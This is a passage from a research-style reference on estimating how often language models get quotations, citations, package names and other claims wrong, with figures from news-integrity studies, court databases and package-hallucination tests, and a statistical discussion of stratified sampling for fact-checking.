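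For the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, journalists reviewed 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had generated in December 2024. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. As worded, this is a rate per quotation, but it's hard to judge how reliable the figure is without knowing the number of quotations.

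The second study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was much larger. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four chatbots. They translated the questions where necessary and told each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Audiences had actually asked these questions, which included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

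Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams rechecked the significant problems the journalists found. This would have removed false alarms but was less likely to find bad quotations that a journalist had accepted.

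Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. The first two percentages below are shares of those 1,053 answers, and the last two are shares of all 2,709. General accuracy comes from a separate question about whether the answer was factually right.

| Chatbot | Answers with quotations | Significant quotation problems | Minor quotation problems | Significant problems with general accuracy | Significant sourcing problems |
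|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 14% | 72% |
| All | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 17% | 31% |

Sourcing problems were the most common. They include answers with no sources and claims that the cited source didn't support. Counting both minor and significant problems, 40% of answers with quotations got something about them wrong. Some of the minor problems may come from translation, because a translated quotation has no single correct wording.

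A chatbot's general accuracy did not reliably predict how well it quoted. Gemini had the lowest rate of general accuracy problems but the highest rate of quotation problems, while Copilot had one of the higher rates of general accuracy problems but by far the lowest rate of quotation problems.

Gemini's poor sourcing probably explains part of this. The journalists compared each quotation with its cited source, and Gemini often gave no link or the wrong one. The journalists chose "don't know" for 10% of Gemini's answers with quotations, compared with 2% to 4% for the other three. Copilot's low rate may be partly due to its shorter answers, which leave less room for quotations.

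False quotations often appeared in answers that were otherwise accurate. The share of answers with a significant problem rose from 17% to 20% when the EBU combined quotations with general accuracy. Allowing for rounding, at least 65 of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems therefore had no other significant accuracy problem. Quotations are therefore worth checking even when the names and dates in a text are correct.

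#### Rates per answer and per quotation

The 12% is a share of answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counts the same as an answer with one. If every answer had three quotations, the error rate per quotation could range from 4%, with one bad quotation in each bad answer, to 12%, with all three bad. The 12% therefore can't be compared with the 13% from the first BBC study, which was apparently a share of quotations.

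The figures also don't directly show whether quotations are wrong more often than other claims. The error rate for general accuracy is higher, but it covers everything in an answer, while the rate for quotations covers only a few sentences. If each answer had three quotations and 20 other claims, and each affected answer had one error of the relevant kind, 4% of quotations would be wrong, compared with less than 1% of other claims.

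Those counts are invented, but quotations probably do have the higher error rate, because the two rates would be equal only if an answer contained very few other claims. Some of the gap would come from the stricter standard for quotations. For example, "drastic" is a fair paraphrase of "savage" but an error inside quotation marks.

#### Changes since the first study

Only the BBC's own answers can be compared across the two studies. The share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, although the first study used paid versions of some chatbots and the second used only free ones. Accuracy problems, including those with quotations, fell from 31% to 25%, but this difference could be due to chance. The EBU gives no separate comparison for quotations.

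No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the figures from October 2025. Those figures are for models that are now old. ChatGPT's answers came from GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as the free default by October 2025.

### Court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It normally includes a case only if the court found, explicitly or implicitly, that someone relied on material an AI system had made up. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

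These totals count cases, and one case can involve many errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* sorts the errors in individual cases into categories that include fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented material. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers used ChatGPT, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The entry for *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) lists four fabrications, two false quotations and five misrepresentations.

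Charlotin's count of false quotations probably understates how many quotations were invented. The lawyers in *Mata* cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations from them, yet Charlotin lists only one false quotation for that case. The category therefore seems to exclude most quotations from invented cases.

Invented cases are probably overrepresented in the database, because it records only the errors that courts noticed. Anyone who looks up an invented case will discover that it doesn't exist. To find a false quotation from a real case, someone has to open the decision and search for the words, and they may notice a misrepresentation only if they read the reasoning.

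The database also can't show how often models make these errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents reach the courts or how many quotations in them are correct. More use of AI, closer scrutiny by judges or better reporting to Charlotin could explain the 729 cases added between May and October, even if the models had improved.

Lawyers also catch some errors before filing. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a US case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were misrepresented or did not appear in the cited rulings, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

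Incidents outside the courts have the same limitation. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) records that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* contained several fabricated and misattributed quotations generated by ChatGPT and Claude. This shows that such quotations can end up in a printed book, but not how often they do.

### The lack of controlled tests

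Few controlled studies seem to have measured how exactly the models of 2025 and 2026 reproduce a source's words. Researchers could run a simple test by giving a model a set of documents, asking it for quotations on a topic and having a program search the documents for each one. This would produce an error rate per quotation without anyone having to judge meaning, though people would still need to check that each quotation names the right speaker and hasn't been cut misleadingly.

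Such a test should also include quotations from memory and from web searches, because a model that copies accurately from a document in its prompt may still invent words when it has seen only a summary. Asking for paraphrases of the same passages would show whether quotations get the meaning wrong more often than other claims do, or have more errors only because their wording has to be exact.

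## Whether the patterns are stable enough to define strata

Groups of claims make useful strata if they pass four tests:

1. A checker can assign every claim to a group before checking it.
2. Error rates differ clearly between the groups.
3. The order of the groups, from most to least accurate, holds for new models and subject areas.
4. The judge, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes equally often in every group.

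A valid sample requires only that claims be assigned to strata in advance. But stratifying is hardly worth the trouble if the strata have similar error rates. If their ranking by error rate changes, a checker who concentrates on the stratum that used to be worst will check the wrong claims. And if the judge is less accurate in one stratum than in another, the difference in their measured error rates may not be real.

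| Grouping | Known before checking? | Clear difference in error rates? | Same order for new models and domains? | Judge equally accurate in every group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | yes | small in GPT-4o's biographies, larger in some summaries | mostly, except for Mistral's models, business descriptions and short answers | doubtful, since sources may omit the minor facts that come late |
| Rarity | yes for subjects, harder for single claims | large between texts, but a rating of the subject can't separate claims within one | usually, but Giordano and Razniewski found no such drop for GPT-5.4 | no, because thin pages omit true facts |
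| Names | yes | unclear, since the prompt often supplies the name | unknown | unknown |
| Numbers and dates | yes | slight in the biographies that Yeh and colleagues analysed | little evidence | doubtful, because simple searches accept misattributed numbers |
| Citations | yes | probably, though the highest rates come from hard questions | uncertain, and with search the errors shift from references to content | no, judges check references better than content |
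| Quotations | yes | probably, judging by the EBU's figures | unknown | only for exact wording, not for misleading cuts |

No grouping clearly passes all four tests. In several cells the problem is missing evidence, not evidence of failure.

### How many checks a grouping saves

Suppose a checker wants to estimate the error rate of a large batch of texts. Each claim counts as 1 if it's wrong and 0 if it's right. If the overall error rate is $p$, the variance of these ones and zeros is $p(1-p)$. Now divide the claims into groups, where group $g$ contains a share $W_g$ of the claims and has an error rate $p_g$. The variance splits into two parts:

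$$p(1-p) = \sum_g W_g\,p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g W_g\,(p_g-p)^2$$

The first sum is the variation within the groups, and the second is the variation between them. Proportional sampling gives each group the same share of the checks as it has of the claims. This fixes the mix of groups in the sample, so only variation within the groups adds to the uncertainty. For the same precision, grouping therefore reduces the number of checks needed by a fraction equal to the second sum divided by $p(1-p)$.

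The biographies that Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write are a good first example. The error rate was 2.92% in the first sentence and 9.21% in the rest, which contained about 60 claims. If the first sentence has four claims, it makes up 4/64 of the text, or 0.0625. The calculation is then:

- overall error rate: 0.0625 × 0.0292 + 0.9375 × 0.0921 = 0.0882
- total variance: 0.0882 × 0.9118 = 0.0804
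- variation between the groups: 0.0625 × (0.0292 − 0.0882)² + 0.9375 × (0.0921 − 0.0882)² = 0.00023
- share saved: 0.00023 / 0.0804 = 0.3%.

Claims after the first sentence are three times as likely to be wrong, but stratifying by position would reduce the number of checks needed only from 1,000 to 997.

The table repeats the calculation for other groupings. The automatic scores for summaries come from the first version of the paper by Yang and colleagues and cover Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles. These are a judge's average scores, treated here as if they were shares of supported claims. The row with human labels covers all eight source lengths. The batch of names, dates and quotations is the invented one from the beginning of this reference. The last two columns compare the errors found in 100 randomly chosen claims with those in 100 from the worst group.

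| Grouping | Error rates | Checks saved | Errors, random claims | Errors, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence and rest, GPT-4o | 3%, 9% | 0.3% | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Fifths of Llama's summaries, automatic judge | 24%, 30%, 28%, 31%, 39% | 1.1% | 30 | 39 |
| Fifths of Llama's summaries, human labels | 9%, 12%, 15%, 16%, 30% | 3.8% | 16 | 30 |
| Names, dates and quotations (invented) | 8%, 15%, 30% | 2.9% | 11 | 30 |
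| Best-known and least-known people, ChatGPT | 20%, 84% | 41% | 52 | 84 |

Only stratifying by rarity saves a large share of the checks, and the saving is at most 41%. That figure assumes that half the claims in a batch are about the best-known people in the 2023 data and half are about the least known. If all five rarity bands were the same size and their error rates were evenly spaced, the saving would be about 21%. Stratifying by rarity also saves checks only across a batch of many biographies, not within a single one.

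The saving is also much smaller for a newer model. For GPT-5's texts about rivers, each judged against one Wikipedia page, grouping by page views would save about 4% if the three tiers were the same size.

Grouping claims can help much more with finding errors than with estimating how many there are. According to the human labels, checking only the last fifth of each Llama summary finds 83% more errors per check than picking claims at random, but the same grouping reduces the checks needed for an estimate by less than 4%. In GPT-4o's biographies, skipping the first sentence finds only 4% more errors per check, because nearly all the claims come after it.

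A small group with a high error rate, such as the 40 quotations in the invented batch, is a good place to start checking, but a checker would soon finish it and learn little about the other 800 claims.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the comparison

These calculations treat the measured error rates as true. Suppose instead that a judge rejects 10% of the supported claims (false alarms) and accepts 10% of the unsupported ones (misses). If $f$ is the rate of false alarms, $m$ the rate of misses and $p$ the true error rate, then

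$$\text{measured rate} = f\,(1-p) + (1-m)\,p$$

If a judge mislabels 10% of both correct and incorrect claims, a group with a true error rate of 5% will have a measured rate of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%. A group with a true rate of 10% will have a measured rate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The second group's true error rate is twice the first's, but its measured rate is less than a third higher. In the first group, 9.5 of every 14 claims the judge rejects are correct.

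If the judge makes mistakes equally often in both groups, the measured error rates may be off, but they still rank the groups correctly. If it makes mistakes more often in one group, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. For example, famous and obscure subjects might both have a true error rate of 10%, and the judge might catch 90% of the errors in each group. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct claims about famous subjects but 20% of those about obscure ones, because the evidence is thin, the measured rates will be 18% and 27%.

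Judges miss errors more often in some kinds of text than in others. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to find errors in the three kinds of text in RAGTruth. Of the texts that contained an error, it caught 91% of the business descriptions, 76% of the answers and 55% of the news summaries. A checker who relied on it would underestimate errors most in the summaries.

GPT-4 Turbo, given only a prompt, caught every business description that contained an error. But only 64% of the descriptions it flagged contained one, which is no better than flagging every description, since about 69% of those in the whole dataset had an error. These judges are old, but they show how a high detection rate in one group can come from a judge that rejects almost everything.

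The type of claim probably also affects how often a judge catches an error. Niu and colleagues separated evident errors, such as wrong numbers and misspelled names, from subtle ones, such as a substituted term that changes the meaning. All the judges they compared caught evident errors more often. Such a judge would make numbers look less accurate than descriptions even if both were wrong equally often.

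People can introduce a similar bias. In a trial run for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims of a research report and did worse as they went on. If tired annotators accept more false claims, they will hide part of any real rise in errors towards the end, but they could also create a false rise by rejecting more true claims. Presenting the claims in random order would remove the link between fatigue and position, though annotators would have to keep finding their place in the report.

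### Invented package names in 2024 and 2026

Code offers an unusually good test of stability because a program can check every claim that a software package exists by looking up its name. Packages are reusable pieces of code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a language model recommends a package that isn't in the registry, an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code.

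Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% of those from open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov then checked the doubtful names against the live registries in two ways, and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counts as invented if no package had it when the model wrote it.

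| Model | Python names | JavaScript names | All names | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The best models' error rate has hardly changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier test to 3.63% for the best model in 2026. But the differences between groups have changed a lot. The earlier test found a large gap between open and commercial models, while in the newer one DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is in the same range as the rest. Churilov tested no smaller open models, so they may still do much worse.

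Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript than in Python, but all five newer models, from 2026, invented more in Python. Agreement between models of the same period is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will last.

The reversal could in principle come from a change in the checking method. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper checked names against a fixed list of packages and wrongly rejected many correct lines of Python. A Python package can be installed under one name and used in code under another (PyYAML becomes "yaml"), and the earlier check counted the second name as an invented package. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this produced 189 false alarms, which added roughly 0.9 percentage points to the Python rate and nothing to the JavaScript rate.

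The gap in the table remains after Churilov removed these false alarms. The same mistake can't explain why JavaScript looked worse in the earlier test, because it would have made Python look worse. The new registry checks corrected the size of the reversal but didn't cause it, because Churilov's earlier versions, which used Spracklen and colleagues' package lists, already found more errors in Python.

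Even if a difference of this size were stable, using it to define strata would make an estimate only slightly more precise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate is three times as high in Python as in JavaScript, but sampling the two languages separately would reduce the number of checks needed by only about 0.6%. The reduction depends on the square of the percentage-point difference between the groups, and that difference is small when errors are rare, even if the ratio is large.

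The models' ranking also depends on what the researcher counts. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented package names but the lowest share of answers that contain one. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. The same problem could affect any comparison between groups with different numbers of refusals.

Two patterns held across all five models. Prompts written by a language model led to more invented package names than questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers (about 5% of names against 2% to 3%). The models also often invented the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five had invented. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they accounted for about 42% of the times a model used an invented name. The exact false claims may carry over between models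 better than the broad categories do, at least for package names. However, two models typically shared only about a fifth of their combined invented names.

Even the correct label can change. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the invented package names, at least one of them with malware. A checker who looks up an old answer today could find a package that didn't exist when the model recommended it.

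### Research reports and risk groups

The types of claim that matter in biographies may not be the right ones for research reports. Huang and colleagues studied reports by research agents from OpenAI and Google and by an open system running on a Qwen model. They found that 27.0% of the claims in their test set had no support, not counting the errors they had planted as tests.

This isn't the error rate of a typical research report, because they deliberately sampled important and risky claims. Their method works as follows:

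1. Rate each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the main argument).
2. Give each level a quota. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1.
3. Have an automatic judge check every claim, and give the ones it doesn't support a greater chance of selection within their level.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can raise the measured error rate. Suppose a level has 100 claims and the judge rejects 20. Half of the rejected claims are actually wrong, as are 10% of the rest, so the true error rate is 18%. If rejected claims are three times as likely to be sampled, they make up 43% of the sample instead of 20%, and the error rate in the sample is 27%. Giving the oversampled claims less weight corrects this, but no weighting can produce an estimate for level 1, which contributes no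 claims.

Huang and colleagues also sorted errors into 22 kinds, grouped by the stage of research at which they arise: collecting evidence, analysing it or generalising from it. One report cited a press release for the claim that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The press release didn't mention the trial, which was still running. Another report gave a correlation of 0.798 between positive emotions, such as hope, and students' engagement. The number was right, but the study hadn't separated positive emotions from negative ones.

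Huang and colleagues don't say how common each kind of error is. A checker couldn't use the kinds as strata anyway, because nobody can tell that a claim credits the wrong study without looking at the study. Wording might work instead, since a program could easily group claims that contain superlatives or causal words. For example, one report called reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, "the most promising approach" for scheduling work in changing conditions, and the expert found no evidence for such a ranking. But the researchers give no error rates for groups based on wording.

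The automatic judge's verdict is a more promising basis for groups. It is available before a person checks anything, and a good judge separates claims far better than position does. The published accuracy, precision and recall of DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' judge, imply that with GPT-4.1 about 14% of the claims it accepted were wrong, and 79% of those it rejected. Sampling these two groups separately would reduce the number of human checks by about 41%, as much as grouping by the extremes of rarity would. For SAFE, which relies on search snippets, the same calculation gives a reduction of only about 5%.

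The figure for DeepFact-Eval is probably too high, mainly because the experts reviewed its verdicts and explanations before settling on the labels that serve as the correct answers. They may sometimes have adopted its mistakes. In addition, 120 of the 621 test claims contained planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim. A version that checked ten related claims together cost $0.21 and would save about 24% by the same calculation.

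### Detectors on unfamiliar claims

A detector can instead estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is false, which takes less work than searching for evidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how well such detectors work on claims unlike their training data. They trained several detectors on PopQA, a collection of simple trivia questions, and tested them on nine datasets. The PopQA test set contained none of the subjects or question templates used in training, so a detector couldn't succeed there by memorising them.

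The table compares their detector, INTRA, with two methods that need no such training. One is to ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that INTRA reads, whether the claim is true. The other is to ask the much larger GPT-4.1. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means the detector rates every false claim as riskier than every true one.

| Claims | INTRA | Asking Llama | Asking GPT-4.1 |
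|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers (PopQA) | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Long answers by Mistral 7B about popular subjects | 66.4 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| Long answers by Llama to WildHallucinations queries | 73.5 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| Fact-checked statements in 25 languages | 57.1 | 51.9 | 62.8 |

INTRA is 16.5 points better than asking Llama on trivia claims, the kind it was trained on, but it has no advantage on claims from long answers. Asking Llama works about as well on both kinds, so the claims from long answers aren't simply harder. INTRA seems to have learned something specific to trivia answers. It still had the best average of the trained detectors across the nine datasets, so it isn't unusually fragile.

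Other detectors were even more specialised. One scored 99.9 on a dataset of statements placing a city in a country, which came from the paper that introduced the method, but only 56 to 57 on claims from long answers. Groups based on fixed features could have the same weakness if someone chooses boundaries such as the last fifth of a text or fewer than 100 page views because they worked well in one dataset.

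The scores also mean different things for different subjects. A simple detector based on the probability the model assigns to a sentence worked better for better-known subjects and failed on the rarest ones. Asking Llama worked best for the rarest group. If a checker uses one risk threshold for all subjects, the "low-risk" group may contain many false claims about obscure people that the detector misses.

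### Fixed groups or a pilot sample

The main argument for fixed groups is that if every checker separates citations, quotations, numbers and other claims in the same way, researchers can easily compare error rates across months and models. They also don't have to use any checks to design the groups, and they can't choose the boundaries after seeing the results.

Fixed groups are also safe as long as the sampling stays proportional. If the groups turn out to have the same error rate, the estimate is still valid and about as precise as one from a simple random sample, and the checker has wasted only the time spent sorting the claims.

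Using old error rates to decide where to check is risky. Suppose a checker expects the second half of a text to be much worse and puts 80% of the checks there, but the two halves have the same error rate. The estimate remains valid if the checker weights each half correctly, but matching the precision of a proportional sample would take 56% more checks. The potential gain is much smaller. If the true error rates were 5% and 10%, the best allocation would put only 58% of the checks in the worse half and would need about 3% fewer checks than a random sample.

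A checker who wants to find errors faces a similar risk. Someone who used Spracklen and colleagues' results to concentrate on JavaScript would find fewer invented packages in 2026 than someone who checked package names at random.

These risks are a reason to re-estimate the error rates on a pilot sample, a small first round of checks on texts from the same model and task. A pilot also accounts for details that a general rule can't cover, such as whether the model used search or how the system assembled a summary. It is most useful when the model or task has changed since the last set of checks.

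The drawback is the time a pilot takes, because detecting small differences requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a pilot needs about 435 claims from each group. For rates of 10% and 30%, it needs about 62 from each. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, including repeated reviews, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that speed, the larger pilot would take about 370 hours and the smaller one about 50.

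A pilot of about 120 claims can't rank every type of claim, but it can show whether one group has a much higher error rate than another. The differences it would miss are mostly too small for stratifying by them to save many checks. Groups with very few claims, such as quotations, may need extra texts to reach 60 claims.

The claims should come from many texts. Errors within one report tend to have common causes, so 60 claims from one report contain less information than three from each of 20 reports. Huang and colleagues allow for this by treating each report, rather than each claim, as the independent unit when they calculate margins of error.

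A checker can also combine the two approaches by keeping the definitions of the groups fixed, so that results remain comparable, and using the pilot only to decide how many checks each group gets. If an automatic judge then labels the remaining claims, the pilot's human labels can show how often it makes mistakes in each group. With 10% false alarms and 10% misses, for example, a measured error rate of 14% is corrected to (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%. But if false alarms were really 12%, the same 14% would imply a true error rate of about 2.6%, so a small pilot can't reliably correct a judge in groups where errors are rare.
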